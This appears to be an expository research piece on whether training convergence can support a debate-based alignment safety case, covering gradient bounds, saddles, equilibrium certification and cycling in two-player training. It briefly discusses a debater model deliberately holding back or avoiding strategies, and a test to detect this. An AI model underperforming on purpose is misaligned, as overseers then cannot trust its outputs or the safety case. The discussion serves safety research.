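### A safety argument that relies on convergence

Some proposals for AI safety depend on training having converged. In AI debate, two models argue over an answer, a human or a simulated human judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honest answers win even when the judge couldn't have found them alone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might use debate training to argue that an AI research agent is safe. The argument requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium,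 where neither debater could gain much by switching to a different policy.

The sketch divides this requirement into three claims: a suitable equilibrium exists that models can reach with realistic computing power, training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global. The evidence for the second claim is that further training brings diminishing returns and the outputs look roughly reasonable. The sketch acknowledges that SGD might get stuck in a local minimum and that it has no good evidence against this. It describes a model deliberately avoiding exploring some strategies as more likely, and it is not presented as a case that anyone could make today.

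When the descent lemma applies to an ordinary loss, a small decrease in the loss implies a small gradient. If a full-batch step with step size 1/L lowers the loss by at most a, the gradient at the start of the step has length at most √(2La). This inference fails at the edge of stability or with noisy gradients.

A small gradient doesn't imply a local minimum. The three-weight network, for example, can stay near its saddle for millions of steps with almost no change in the loss. The loss curve can also flatten because the schedule has reduced the step size. Chandramoorthy and colleagues note that a rapidly vanishing step size can make the weights converge to arbitrary points. At a constant step size, a flat curve may only mean that the weights are oscillating. For twice-differentiable networks, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the weights follow an invariant measure that isn't confined to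 stationary points, a sufficiently small step size lowers the average loss at the next step.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the sketch's authors work, notes in its *Learning Theory* research agenda that guarantees stated at an equilibrium hold only if training converges sufficiently. It asks whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum. Detecting this is NP-hard in general. The certificate that Safran and Shamir used on small networks requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be clearly positive, but large networks usually have many near zero.

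A certificate of a local minimum would also guarantee little about distant policies. Suppose one debater's pay-off lies between 0 and 1, its gradient has length 0.01 and L = 200. Moving the weights by a distance r can then raise the pay-off by at most 0.01r + 100r². This bound is about 0.01 for r = 0.01, but for r = 0.1 it exceeds 1, the most the pay-off could rise anyway.

Debate adds another difficulty because it is a game between two learners. Suppose one player adjusts x to lower the product xy while the other adjusts y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. With very small simultaneous gradient steps, the players circle around it indefinitely, and xy averages zero over each circuit, which is its value at the equilibrium. Debaters could likewise keep circling without converging while their win rate stays steady.

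In this example, freezing y at 1 and training x further exposes the problem, because the pay-off falls immediately. To detect a debater that holds back, Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest training one debater further against a frozen opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is better evidence than a flat curve, but only about the strategies that the extra training could find.

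Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that earlier work on debate mostly analysed the game and neglected how debaters learn. Training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. They construct problems on which cooperating debaters can learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but opposing debaters cannot. In their model, debaters see the judge's verdicts but not the true answers, and a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. A flat reward curve therefore can't show that the answers are correct unless the judge is also reliable.

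In its agenda, UK AISI also asks for a critical learning rate that would guarantee debate training converges to an honest equilibrium. Measurements by Cohen and colleagues suggest one obstacle, since a rate that is safe for the curvature at the start of training can be hundreds of times too large later.
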